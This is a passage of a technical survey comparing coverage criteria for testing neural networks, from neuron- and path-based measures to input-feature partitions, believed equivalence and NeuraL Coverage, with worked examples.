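The network answers all four tests correctly, but the tests miss three activation patterns: all neurons on, only h1 on, and only h2 on. These patterns contain 98% of the area where the network is wrong. The failures here depend on the state of all three neurons, and covering every combination of two neurons doesn't guarantee covering every combination of three. Experience with software settings doesn't show whether faults in real networks usually involve only a few neurons, which remains an open question.

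Odena and Goodfellow's tool, TensorFuzz, stores the outputs of chosen neurons for each input as a vector (a list of numbers) rather than as on/off states. They note that almost every input produces a new vector, so counting each one as new coverage would be useless. TensorFuzz therefore counts an input as new only if its vector is farther than a set distance L from every vector already stored. They often get good results using only the logits (the raw scores for each label) or the layer before them.

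There is no fixed list of targets, so the result is a count rather than a percentage, and it can depend on the order of the tests. Take the inputs (0.2, −2), (1, −2) and (1.8, −2) in the example network, with L = 1. Only h1 is on, with outputs of 0.2, 1 and 1.8. If the tester runs them in this order, the first input counts, the second doesn't because it is only 0.8 from the first, and the third does because it is 1.6 from the first, so the total is two. If the tester starts with the middle input, the other two are each 0.8 from it and the total is one. DeepTest's "similar coverage" has the same problem with transitivity.

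Two later criteria resemble this one, as Guo and colleagues describe them. Gradient vector coverage applies a distance rule to gradients, which measure how sensitive the network's output is to its last set of weights. DeepImportance selects the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions, sorts each one's outputs on the training data into clusters in advance, and reports the share of cluster combinations that the tests reach. If each output belongs to exactly one cluster, this gives a true partition with a finite number of classes, but the number still multiplies with every neuron selected. NeuraL Coverage, which measures how widely a layer's outputs vary, has no discrete targets.

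### Pairs of inputs

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) starts from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion that aviation guidance uses for the most critical software. When a decision depends on several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the ticket program gives a discount to anyone who is under 12 or has a student card. An adult without a card pays full price, a child without a card gets the discount, and an adult with a card also gets it. These three tests achieve full MC/DC because the first and second differ only in age, and the first and third differ only in the card.

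In Sun and colleagues' version, a neuron in one layer plays the part of the condition and a neuron in the next layer the part of the decision. A neuron's sign is positive if its sum before ReLU is at least 0 and negative otherwise. Two inputs together cover a pair of neurons under sign-sign coverage if three things hold:

- the first neuron has a different sign for the two inputs
- every other neuron in its layer keeps its sign
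- the second neuron has a different sign for the two inputs.

Their example has two inputs, x1 and x2, and three neurons in the first hidden layer, with these sums before ReLU:

- a1 = 4·x1 + x2
- a2 = −2·x2
- a3 = −x1 + x2

One of the neurons in the next layer has the sum b1 = 2·ReLU(a1) − 7·ReLU(a2) + ReLU(a3). The two test inputs give:

| Input | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
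| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

The sign of a1 changes from positive to negative. The signs of a2 and a3 stay the same, since 0 counts as positive. The sign of b1 changes, so the two inputs cover the pair (a1, b1).

In this example, a2 causes the whole sign change in b1, though Sun and colleagues take the example as evidence that a1 independently affects b1. Turning a1 off removes only 0.8 from b1, which would bring it to exactly 0, and their rule still counts 0 as positive. The drop to −14 comes from a2, which rises from 0 to 2 and has a weight of −7. The rule allows this because it keeps the signs of the other neurons fixed but lets their values change. This can't happen in ordinary MC/DC, because a condition is either true or false and has no other value that could change.

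The other three criteria replace one or both sign changes with a large change in value:

- Value-sign coverage: no neuron in the first layer changes sign, but the first neuron's value changes substantially and the second neuron changes sign.
- Sign-value coverage: the first neuron alone in its layer changes sign, and the second keeps its sign but changes substantially in value.
- Value-value coverage: no neuron in the first layer changes sign and neither does the second neuron, but both neurons of the pair change substantially in value.

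The tester has to decide what "substantially" means. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the second neuron's value to grow at least twofold for sign-value coverage and fivefold for value-value coverage. They admit these choices are experimental, and they set no requirement for the first neuron's value. A tester can also replace single neurons with groups of neurons that represent a feature.

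Each criterion has one target for every pair of neurons in adjacent layers, so two adjacent layers of 100 neurons each give 10,000 targets. Each target is a set of input pairs, so a single input can't hit it. Because the criteria don't divide single inputs into classes, the idea of "one test per class" doesn't apply, although the tests can still be useful. Sun and colleagues prove that full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage, because a neuron that changes sign must be on for one of the two inputs. Full sign-sign coverage does not guarantee a test for every activation pattern, which a stricter criterion called safety coverage requires.

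### Distance from the training data

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) argues that a network is more likely to make mistakes on inputs unlike those it trained on, so a test set should range from familiar inputs to strange ones. The measure it proposes, surprise adequacy, has two main versions. Both compare an input's activation trace, the list of neuron outputs the input produces, with the traces of the training inputs.

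The likelihood version estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one. It centres a bell-shaped function on every training trace, averages the values of these functions at the new trace, and takes the negative logarithm of the average. A trace with few training traces nearby gets a high value. To keep the calculation manageable, the method uses only one layer and drops neurons whose outputs hardly vary.

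The distance version works only for classifiers and takes three steps:

1. Find the nearest training trace with the same predicted label as the new input, and call its distance from the new trace d1.
2. From that training trace, find the nearest training trace with a different predicted label, and call the distance between the two d2.
3. Divide d1 by d2.

A high value means that the input is far from its own label's training data compared with the gap between labels.

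Surprise coverage divides surprise values from 0 to a chosen limit U into n equal buckets and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test. Each input has one surprise value, so it falls into at most one bucket, and a test set needs at least n inputs to fill all n. Adding one class for a surprise of exactly 0 and another for values above U makes the buckets a partition. The limit is necessary because inputs can be arbitrarily strange, and a very strange one may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. The choice of U also changes the score. If no test has a surprise above 1, raising U from 1 to 2 caps coverage at 50%.

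The inputs in a bucket are equally surprising but need not have anything else in common. Suppose the example network's training data consisted of (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled A, and (−1, −1), labelled B. For the new input (1.5, −0.9), the trace is (1.5, 0, 0) and the nearest A trace is (1, 0, 0), at a distance of 0.5. The B trace nearest to that A trace is (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 1, so the surprise is 0.5. For (−1.2, 1.5), the trace is (0, 1.5, 0) and the surprise is again 0.5. The two inputs share a bucket however narrow the buckets are, but they activate different neurons. The network labels both A, which is right for the first and wrong for the second.

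Guo and colleagues list other ways to measure the distance. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the data in different directions, and another uses the local structure of the data around each input. A related criterion counts only the buckets with the highest surprise. All of these reduce each trace to a single number, so very different traces can end up in the same bucket.

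### Paths and causal links

Every input to a network passes through every layer, rather than following one of several branches as in a program, so researchers have to decide which neurons belong to a path. Guo and colleagues describe a simple solution, DeepPath, in which a path is a sequence of connected neurons and each combination of on/off states along it is a target. Another criterion, DeepCon, multiplies a neuron's output by the weight of its connection to a neuron in the next layer and counts the connection as covered when the product exceeds a threshold.

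*NPC* (2022) identifies the neurons that contributed most to the network's answer. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of the predicted label and distributes it backwards through the layers, giving each neuron a share according to its contribution. The shares in each layer add up to the score. In each layer, *NPC* selects neurons in order from the largest positive share down until their total exceeds a chosen fraction α of the score. These are the layer's critical neurons, and the critical neurons of all layers make up the input's critical decision path.

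Comparing a new input with the path of every training example would take too many comparisons, so for each label the method clusters the training examples with similar paths. It then merges the paths in each cluster into one reference path, keeping only neurons that occur in more than a fraction β of them. The method compares a new input, layer by layer, with every reference path for its predicted label, using the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of critical neurons. It divides the similarity range from 0 to 1 into m buckets, and each bucket is a coverage target.

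With ten labels, four clusters per label, five layers and 100 buckets, there are 10 × 4 × 5 × 100 = 20,000 targets, and one test can hit up to 20. The targets in neuron path coverage are degrees of similarity to a path, so two inputs can hit the same target without sharing a critical neuron. For example, if a reference path contains neurons 1 to 4 in some layer, an input with critical neurons 1 and 2 and another with critical neurons 3 and 4 both have a similarity of 0.5. The formula's lowest bucket begins just above 0. An input that shares no critical neuron with the reference path in a layer has a similarity of exactly 0, so it adds nothing to coverage there, although it is the clearest case of the unknown decision logic that the method is meant to find.

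The second version of the criterion also uses the neurons' outputs. For each cluster, it finds the training example whose path is most similar to the new input's and measures the distance between the two inputs' neuron outputs along the reference path. It then sorts these distances into buckets up to a chosen limit, as surprise coverage does.

Markov chain coverage (2025) builds on the same critical paths. Guo and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues turn these paths into a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. They measure how much these probabilities differ between training and test data, and again count the share of buckets that the differences fall into. The buckets describe how unusual the movement through the layers is, so they too can group inputs with different paths.

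In *CC*, Ji, Ma and colleagues propose a criterion based on cause and effect. Zhenlan Ji explains in *DL_CC*, the project's code repository, that earlier criteria don't capture how one neuron influences later ones. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the method runs the tests and infers a graph in which each link means that one neuron's activity affects another's. It then compares this graph with a reference graph and checks which reference links the tests can contradict.

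The targets of causal coverage are links between neurons. Showing that one neuron affects another requires comparing several runs in which the first neuron behaves differently, so causal coverage, like Sun and colleagues' criteria, doesn't assign single inputs to classes.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a sentence or a recording, one item at a time. After each item it updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that carries information forward to the next step. Each test input is a whole sequence, and a neuron's output can change from step to step.

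Guo and colleagues describe DeepStellar, which turns this process into a state machine. It reduces the hidden states to fewer dimensions, groups them into abstract states, and records which abstract states follow one another when the network processes the training data. Its basic state coverage measures how many abstract states the tests visit out of those the training data reached. Basic transition coverage does the same for moves between states, and a boundary criterion applies to states the training data never reached.

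One sequence usually passes through several states, so it belongs to several of the criterion's sets, just as one run of a program executes many statements. Covering every state doesn't guarantee covering every transition between states. If three states and every possible transition among them occurred in training, there are nine transitions to cover, including those from a state to itself. A sequence that goes from the first state to the second and then to the third covers all three states but only two of the transitions.

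Other criteria for recurrent networks are defined on individual components. One TESTRNN target is met when a component's value changes by a large amount from one step to the next. RNN-Test checks which hidden units reach the maximum value at some point, and divides the range of the memory cells' values into intervals, much like k-multisection coverage.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have attention layers that assign a weight to each pair of tokens (words or pieces of words). The weight determines how much one token affects the processing of the other. Odena and Goodfellow pointed out that Sun and colleagues' criteria have no obvious extension to attention. MNCOVER (2022), the only transformer criterion in Guo and colleagues' survey, adapts k-multisection coverage instead. It divides the range each attention-layer value took in training into equal sections and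 counts how many sections the tests reach. It covers both the values that represent single words and the weights between pairs of words.

A text of 20 tokens has 400 ordered pairs, counting each token paired with itself, so MNCOVER uses masks to filter out the less important words and pairs. It scores the remaining values one at a time, so a small set of texts could reach every section of every value and still miss most of their combinations, as the four tests did on the example network.

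### The criteria side by side

In the table, N is the number of neurons in the network and n the number in one layer.

| Criterion | When two inputs count as the same | Number of targets | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Both push a given neuron above the threshold | N | Threshold, scaling |
| k-multisection coverage | A given neuron's outputs fall in the same section of its training range | k × N | k |
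| Neuron boundary coverage | Both push a given neuron above its training maximum, or both below its minimum | 2 × N | Margin around the training range |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Both push a given neuron above its training maximum | N | Margin above the training range |
| Top-k neuron coverage | A given neuron is among the k strongest in its layer for both | N | k |
| Top-k patterns | The same k neurons are strongest in every layer | No fixed list; at most the product of C(n, k) over all layers | k |
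| t-way combinations (DeepCT) | A given group of t neurons has the same on/off states | C(n, t) × 2^t per layer for dense coverage | t |
| Distance clusters (TensorFuzz) | Their outputs are within distance L of the same stored vector | No fixed list | L, neurons to record |
| Sign-sign coverage and its three variants | Not defined for single inputs; two inputs together hit a target | Number of neuron pairs in adjacent layers | Size of a substantial change (variants only), any grouping of neurons |
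| Surprise coverage | Their surprise values fall in the same bucket | Number of buckets | Distance measure, layers, upper limit, number of buckets |
| Neuron path coverage | They have the same predicted label and about the same similarity to a given reference path in a given layer | Labels × clusters × layers × buckets | α, β, number of clusters, number of buckets |
| Causal coverage | Not defined for single inputs; several runs together hit a target | Number of links in the reference graph | How to infer the graph |
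| State coverage (DeepStellar) | Both sequences pass through a given abstract state | Number of abstract states visited in training | Number of dimensions, size of the abstract states |
| Mask neuron coverage (MNCOVER) | A given attention-layer value falls in the same section | Sections × values left after masking | Number of sections |

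## Classes drawn from what the inputs mean

A tester can also sort inputs by their content, such as a road at night, a slanted 7 or a sad sentence, without looking inside the network. Testers call this black-box testing, and the basic method is almost thirty years older than neuron coverage.

### Categories and their values

*The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) describes a procedure for designing tests of ordinary software. The tester reads the program's specification, lists the aspects of the input that could affect the result (the categories), and divides each category into a few values. The tester then describes a test by choosing one value from every category, and finds an input that fits the description.

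For a network that detects vehicles in road images, the categories might be time of day (day or night), weather (clear or snow) and vehicle ahead (yes or no). These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The combinations form a partition if every image has exactly one value in each category. An image taken in rain fits neither weather value, so the tester would have to add rain as a third.

Testers choose the classes based on what they believe about the program. In one of Ostrand and Balcer's examples, a tester divides the inputs of a sorting program into lists of length 0, length 1, lengths 2 to 100, and anything longer. Putting lengths 2 to 100 in one class means the tester believes any of them is as good a test as any other. That belief comes mainly from experience of where errors tend to occur.

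Their main example is a command that searches a file for a piece of text. Seven categories give 1,944 combinations, some of them contradictory, such as an empty search text that contains several blanks. Ruling out the contradictions leaves 678. Testing each error condition only once, instead of with every other combination, reduces the number to 125, and doing the same for three other unusual values leaves 40. The first reduction follows from logic, but the other two depend on the tester's judgement that the remaining categories make no difference in those cases.

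Ostrand and Balcer's colleagues worked from a written specification when they used the method on a program with 91 main procedures. Their 1,022 tests found 39 bugs, and an independent group then found 19 faults in the code that the tests had missed. The developer of a network usually has no such specification and must decide which aspects of a road image matter.

### Too many combinations

Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, worked out how many tests this approach needs for automated driving. If there are m categories with at least S values each, covering every combination takes at least S^m tests, because each test covers only one combination. They expect m to reach 50 easily. Even with two values each, that means 2^50 tests, or about 10^15.

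The usual remedy is to cover every combination of values for each set of γ categories, as DeepCT does for neurons. There are C(m, γ) ways to choose the categories, and each choice has at most S^γ combinations of values, where S is now the largest number of values in any category. So C(m, γ)·S^γ tests are always enough. For pairs among 50 two-valued categories, that is 1,225 × 4 = 4,900 tests.

This limit allows a separate test for every pair of values, but each image has a value in all 50 categories and so covers 1,225 pairs at once. If every combination can occur, 14 tests are enough:

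- Number the categories from 0 to 49 and write each number with six binary digits. In the first test, each category takes its first value if its first digit is 0 and its second value if that digit is 1. The next five tests use the other digits in the same way.
- Six more tests swap all the values. Any two categories differ in at least one digit, so these twelve tests give them both of the combinations in which one has its first value and the other its second.
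- The last two tests give every category its first value and every category its second value.

Pairwise coverage is cheap, but it leaves almost all of the 10^15 combinations untested. In the road example, four images cover every pair:

| Time | Weather | Vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Clear | No |
| Day | Snow | Yes |
| Night | Clear | Yes |
| Night | Snow | No |

None of them shows a vehicle on a snowy night, which may well be the hardest case for the detector.

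### Believed equivalence

Even a test set that covers all eight combinations contains perhaps one image of a vehicle on a snowy night, and the network may handle other such images differently. Cheng and Yan accept this and define a weaker kind of class. Their definition needs three things:

- categories in which every input has exactly one value
- an evaluation function, which assigns a result to each input and the network's output for it, such as "correct" or "steers left"
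- the set of tests run so far.

The network demonstrates believed equivalence if any two tests in the set that have the same value in every category also have the same result. This condition does not apply to untested inputs. A class with only one test meets it automatically, since there is no other test to compare it with.

A new test is inconsistent if its class already contains a test with a different result. What should happen next depends on whether the network is at fault. If it is, the developers should change it until the results agree. If the network works as intended, the class was too coarse, and the tester should refine the categories in one of two ways:

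- Refinement by cut splits one value in two. For example, "vehicle ahead" could become "white vehicle ahead" and "vehicle of another colour ahead". This helps only if the cut separates the new test from the tests it conflicts with.
- Refinement by expansion adds a category with two values, one for all the old tests and one for the new test. This always restores consistency.

Cheng and Yan give the example of a detector that misses a white truck in heavy snow. They would refine the categories by snow and by the vehicle's colour. The new classes describe the detector's behaviour more accurately, but it still misses the truck, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. A tester can also make any set of classes fit any inconvenient result by giving the input that produced it a class of its own.

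Refining the categories can undo full coverage of pairs, since the new test may be the only one with the new value. If the tester adds a category to 50 two-valued ones, the new value forms 100 pairs with the existing values, and the new test covers 50 of them. A second test with the new value and the opposite value in each of the 50 categories would cover the rest, if such an input exists.

### Repairing and refining the example network

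The example network shows both responses. The categories are whether x1 is positive and whether x2 is positive, which gives four classes, and the evaluation result is the network's label. Four tests cover the classes. The network correctly labels (0.6, 0.6) as A, and (0.3, −1), (−1, 0.3) and (−1, −1) as B.

The new test (1.5, 1) gets the label B, but (0.6, 0.6) is in the same class and got A. The correct label for both is A, so the network mislabels (1.5, 1). Changing the weight on h3 from −2 to 0 corrects the error and leaves the other four labels unchanged.

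The next input, (1.5, −0.2), is labelled A. It is in the same class as (0.3, −1), which was labelled B. Both labels are correct this time, so the class is too coarse. Splitting the positive values of x1 at 1 separates the two inputs and makes six classes. The six tests cover all six classes, and every label is correct.

The repaired network is still wrong on 23% of the square. For example, it labels (1.2, −1) as A, although the inputs sum to only 0.2. This input is in the same class as (1.5, −0.2), which also got A, so the method finds no inconsistency. Using "right or wrong" as the evaluation result would have exposed the conflict, but the tester would then need an oracle for every new test. More cuts would not fully solve the problem either, because part of the border between right and wrong answers is the diagonal x1 + x2 = 0.5, and cuts at fixed values of x1 and x2 can follow a diagonal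 only in steps.

Cheng and Yan used the same kind of cuts on a network that keeps a car in its lane. The network has six inputs, such as the car's sideways speed, and they sorted its output into five steering directions. Each input started with a single interval, and their tool made a cut whenever a new test conflicted with an old one. After 80,000 tests, the six inputs had 41, 22, 18, 15, 16 and 3 intervals. That makes about 11.7 million combinations, of which the tests can have reached at most 0.7%.

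New cuts became rare towards the end, which Cheng and Yan attribute to most new tests being consistent with existing ones. However, a test that falls in an empty class also counts as consistent, and more than 99% of the classes were empty. The classes also depended on the order in which the tool tried the inputs. After 1,000 tests, sideways speed had 28 intervals when the tool tried it first and one when it tried it last.

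Cheng and Yan replace premise 3, that the network handles all the inputs in one class alike, with the claim that no two tests have yet contradicted this. They call any combination of categories only a "candidate" for an equivalence class. A tester can check this weaker claim, but it doesn't justify using one test to represent the untested inputs in its class, which was the purpose of having classes.

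### Features learned from the data

A tester can train a second network to find the categories instead of asking an expert to choose them. One option is a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. If the rebuilt images resemble the originals, the numbers must capture most of what varies between images, such as the slant of a digit or the thickness of its lines. Training also pushes each number towards a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

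The compression relies on what researchers call the manifold hypothesis. It holds that realistic images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images, and that far fewer numbers than there are pixels can describe a position within it. Byun and Rayadurgam proposed using this smaller space for testing in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), where they searched it for new test images. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a coverage criterion, Manifold Combination Coverage:

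1. Encode every test image as d numbers.
2. Cut the range of each number into k intervals that contain equal shares of the training images.
3. Count the combinations of intervals that contain at least one test, and divide by k^d.

Every image falls into exactly one combination, so the classes form a partition. In an example with d = 2 and k = 10, Byun and colleagues encoded 45 handwritten digits, deliberately leaving out all 2s and 6s, and covered 34 of the 100 classes. The decoder can generate an image for an empty class. Some of the generated images were 2s and 6s, and one was a 0 in a style that the tests lacked. Such an image shows a tester what kind of input to look for, which an uncovered section of a neuron's range does not.

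Two numbers can't describe much more than simple digits, but the number of classes grows quickly as more numbers are added. Byun and colleagues used seven in their experiments, which gives 78,125 classes if each number's range is split into five intervals and 279,936 if it is split into six. Their largest test sets had 10,000 images, enough to cover at most 13% of the classes with five intervals and 4% with six.

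### Counting only realistic inputs

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, see several problems with this criterion. For some of their datasets, the full set of combinations would have around 10^81 members. Some of the encoder's numbers carry no information about the image. The encoder also assigns numbers to any image at all, including random noise, so meaningless tests can raise coverage. Their own criterion works in six steps:

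1. Use a detector to remove images unlike the training data. Their preferred detector trains the encoder further on the single test image and measures how much the autoencoder's fit improves. A large improvement means that the image is unusual.
2. Encode the remaining images.
3. Ignore the numbers that hardly vary from one image to another.
4. Discard images that lie too near the centre of the distribution or too far from it. In a normal distribution with many dimensions, nearly all points lie in a shell around the centre. The tester chooses how much of the distribution the shell should contain, such as 99.99%.
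5. Cut the range of each remaining number into intervals of equal probability.
6. Report the share of feasible t-way combinations of intervals that the tests reach. A combination is feasible if part of it lies in the shell.

The last step gives a denominator that excludes impossible combinations, which is very hard to calculate for activation patterns.

Dola and colleagues demonstrate the steps on four images from a set of simple white shapes on a black background. The detector removes one image, which is entirely black. The encoder produces ten numbers, five of which carry no information. The other five have four intervals each, so there are 20 targets when t = 1. The three remaining images reach 11 of them, or 55%, and two images made with the decoder reach the other nine. Five images can cover all 20 targets because each image hits one interval for every number, as with k-multisection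 coverage. The main experiments use a much stricter setting, with 20 intervals and t = 3.

Dola and colleagues could also use the set of shapes to check whether the learned numbers reflect real differences, because its makers generated every image from a known shape, size, rotation and position. They compared adding images with a new value of one feature to adding about nine times as many images with values already present. The smaller but more varied addition raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. Rotation was an exception, which they suspect is because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. The criterion seems to respond more to variety than to the number of tests.

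The list of combinations to cover also depends heavily on the autoencoder. For a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, three types of autoencoder kept 11, 25 and 63 informative numbers. With 20 intervals and t = 3, that makes 1.3 million, 18.4 million and 318 million combinations before removing the infeasible ones. Dola and colleagues recommend the autoencoder whose numbers come closest to a normal distribution. This makes the count of feasible combinations more accurate, but it doesn't show that the features matter to the network under test.

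The choice of detector in the first step also matters. Of 2,000 altered photographs, three detectors accepted 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845. *TEASMA* (2023) considers the filter an advantage over white-box criteria, because unrealistic inputs can't distort the coverage figure. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that the inputs a system meets in use may differ from those in training, so adequate testing may require some inputs from outside the training distribution. A driving network's camera, for example, may well meet light conditions that the training data lacked, though there is no need to test the network on random noise. In Dola and colleagues' experiments, the detector rejected the vast majority of the digit and clothing images whose brightness a tool had changed. A filter this strict might also discard images like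 the darkened photograph that made one of Pei and colleagues' networks steer into the guardrail.

Other tools generate tests for these classes directly. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) combines intervals of the learned features to produce varied and rare images, and Dola reports in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* that the resulting test sets reach 100% coverage. Generating an image for each chosen combination makes full coverage easier to reach, but the new images still need correct labels.

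### Feature maps

Learned features need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) uses features that people can name. Human assessors look at sample inputs, name the features they notice and rate each input on them. The researchers then look for a formula that measures each feature. For handwritten digits, the formula's results correlated with the assessors' ratings at 0.90 for breaks in the line and 0.67 for boldness. The correlation for smoothness was only 0.05, so classes based on that formula would have barely reflected what the assessors meant by smooth.

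Two features make a grid, called a feature map, in which each cell is a class, such as bold digits with few breaks. The DeepHyperion tool fills the map by searching:

1. Place some sample inputs in their cells.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and slightly alter the input in it.
3. Run the network on the altered input and work out which cell it belongs to.
4. Keep it if that cell is empty or if it comes closer to a failure than the input already there.
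5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the time runs out.

For digits, the tool measures closeness to failure by how far the network's confidence in the correct label exceeds its confidence in the next most likely one. To keep the inputs realistic, it alters the curves that make up a digit or a road instead of individual pixels.

Each cell holds the worst input the search found for it, so the method depends less on premise 3 than does a criterion that accepts any input from a class. A cell may still contain a failure that the search missed. Empty cells are also hard to interpret, because the map grows as the search discovers new feature values. If the first two inputs land in cells (2, 3) and (5, 1), the map becomes a rectangle of 12 cells, and the tester doesn't know whether inputs exist for the other ten.

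Dola and colleagues object that the approach needs human expertise. Zohdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that good features can be hard to define when a system's inputs are complex.

### Sentences sorted by emotion

Text can be divided into categories based on grammar. Karbasizadeh, Faghih and Golshanrad (2024), in *Effective Black Box Testing of Sentiment Analysis Classification Networks*, tested transformers that detect emotion in text. Their four categories are the emotions of a sentence's verb, adjective, adverb and noun. Each can be joy, anger, sadness, fear or surprise, and nouns can also be "neutral". They count 6^4 = 1,296 combinations, although by their definition only nouns have a sixth value, which would make 5 × 5 × 5 × 6 = 750. They cover pairs and triples of values rather than all four-way combinations, partly because sentences with all four kinds of emotional word tend to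 be unclear.

They describe these classes as a partition, but many sentences don't fit it. One of their examples, "She laughed when I saw her", has two verbs and no adjective or adverb. A strict partition would need a rule for choosing between the verbs and a value for a missing word. The categories also don't account for how words combine. "She is happy" and "She is not happy" contain the same joyful adjective, so that category doesn't distinguish them.

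The existing test data, a collection of tweets, lacked combinations such as a sad verb with a joyful adverb. Karbasizadeh and colleagues had the language model Claude 3 Opus write sentences to fill the gaps and used a weighted vote of six existing classifiers to label them. Coverage rose by 16% on average and accuracy fell by 6.5%. Wrong labels may explain some of the fall, because a vote among classifiers is probably least reliable for sentences with mixed emotions.

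### Classes by meaning and classes by activity

Byun and colleagues point out that developers may retrain a network hundreds of times while adjusting its settings. Each retraining changes the weights and which inputs activate a given neuron. A neuron coverage figure measured before retraining then no longer applies, even if the tests are the same.

Changing the activation function can have a similar effect. Sigmoid outputs are always above 0, so with a threshold of 0, a single input covers practically every sigmoid neuron. Tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1, so coverage is lower even if the network performs equally well.

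Classes based on meaning don't depend on the network's weights. A picture of a snowy night stays in the same class after retraining, so the tester must rerun the tests but can keep the classes and the coverage figure. The same is true of learned features unless the autoencoder is retrained. Classes based on meaning are also easier to explain than classes based on neuron activations, because a colleague can photograph a truck on a snowy night but wouldn't know what to photograph to put neuron 12 in its seventh section. In Byun and colleagues' experiments, their criterion was better than the white-box ones at selecting tests with a balanced mix of labels, but how well it found failures varied by task.

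The drawback is that the network may not make the distinctions people make. The most meaningful way to divide the example network's inputs is by their correct label. The inputs that should get A cover 6.125 units of the square's area, and the original network is wrong on 3 of those units, or 49%. The inputs that should get B cover 9.875 units, and it is wrong on 3.75 of them, or 38%. Since the network gets much of each class right and much of it wrong, a tester can infer little about the rest of a class from one test.

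Ostrand and Balcer describe an earlier method by Weyuker and Ostrand that intersects the groups of inputs a program should treat alike with the groups it does treat alike. For a network, this could mean dividing the pictures of snowy nights by activation pattern, which would bring back the enormous number of classes. Even then, one test might not represent its class. In the example network, (0.3, −1) and (1, −1) should both be labelled B and both switch on only h1, but the network labels only the first correctly.

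## What it takes for a class to be covered

One test input is enough to cover a class. The tester runs the input through the network, a tool works out which class it falls in, and that class counts as covered from then on. One input is also enough for most kinds of target, but a few, such as those of sign-sign coverage, need two.

### Reaching a class, checking it and testing it enough

A test input covers a class by reaching it, even if the network's output is wrong. In the example network, the input (1, −1) covers the class in which only h1 is on. The network outputs A when the correct answer is B, but the class is covered whether or not anyone notices the mistake. Ordinary software testing has the same convention. Zhu, Hall and May explain in their 1997 survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, that testers must check a program's outputs, but that the measured coverage doesn't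 depend on the result of that check.

This matters more for networks because correct labels are hard to get. A tool can raise coverage with thousands of generated inputs before anyone has judged the outputs. Sun and colleagues avoid most of the labelling by accepting the network's answer for a new input if it gives the same answer for a correctly labelled input within a set distance. This oracle can catch adversarial examples, but it doesn't work for inputs far from all the labelled ones, even though those inputs still count towards coverage.

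A stricter rule could count a class as covered only after someone has checked the output of a test in it. This would work as long as the rule didn't also require the output to be correct. Zhu and colleagues recount that the original definition of mutation testing accepted a test set as adequate only if the program passed every test in it. Elaine Weyuker pointed out that an adequate set would then become inadequate if a tester added a test that exposed a bug, and she suggested dropping the condition.

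A class can also be covered without being tested enough. If a tester covers the same class with (0.3, −1), the network answers correctly. Adding (1, −1) reveals a failure but leaves coverage unchanged. A tester can require ten tests per class instead of one, or report how many tests each class received. The number needed depends on how much the network's correctness varies within the class, which a coverage percentage does not measure.

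### Three properties of a usable measure

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two uses of a coverage criterion. It can measure how thorough a test set is, and it can tell a tester when to stop. Any measure becomes a stopping rule once the tester picks a level, such as 90%. To serve both purposes, a measure needs three properties:

- Monotonicity: adding tests never lowers coverage. If every test in set X is also in set Y, the coverage of X is at most the coverage of Y.
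- Order independence: running the same tests in a different order gives the same coverage.
- A known maximum: the tester can tell how far there is to go.

A count of the targets hit on a fixed list has all three properties. Later tests can't undo a hit, the order of the hits doesn't change the count, and the maximum is the length of the list. TensorFuzz has no fixed list of clusters, and the number of clusters can depend on the order of the tests, as the example with three inputs showed.

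Zhu and colleagues also include a law of diminishing returns among their axioms. The more tests a set already contains, the less a given new test can add to its coverage. Ordinary counting satisfies this law, but sign-sign coverage doesn't. Each sign-sign target needs two inputs, so the first input in a test set covers nothing, but the same input may cover many targets when added to a set that contains suitable partners. A tester who uses sign-sign coverage therefore shouldn't discard a test just because it has added nothing so far.

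### NeuraL Coverage: measuring without thresholds

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2023) introduces NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely each layer's outputs vary over the test set and uses no list of targets.

For a single neuron, the measure is the variance, the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. For two neurons i and j, it is the covariance:

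cov(i, j) = average of (output of i − mean of i) × (output of j − mean of j)

The covariance is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer of m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all m × m covariances and divides by the number of them:

NLC of a layer = (1 / m²) × Σ |cov(i, j)|

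The NLC of the network is the sum over its layers.

Yuan and colleagues avoid thresholds for two main reasons. A threshold reduces a continuous output to "on" or "off". In a small digit network they built, images of a single digit pushed both neurons of one layer over the threshold, so images of other digits could not raise that layer's neuron coverage any further. Someone also has to choose the threshold, and earlier papers gave little guidance on how. NLC has no settings, responds to any change in the spread of the outputs and takes account of how neurons vary together. It is also fast, taking 4.4 seconds for 10,000 small photographs, compared with 2.3 for neuron coverage and more than seven minutes for top-k patterns.

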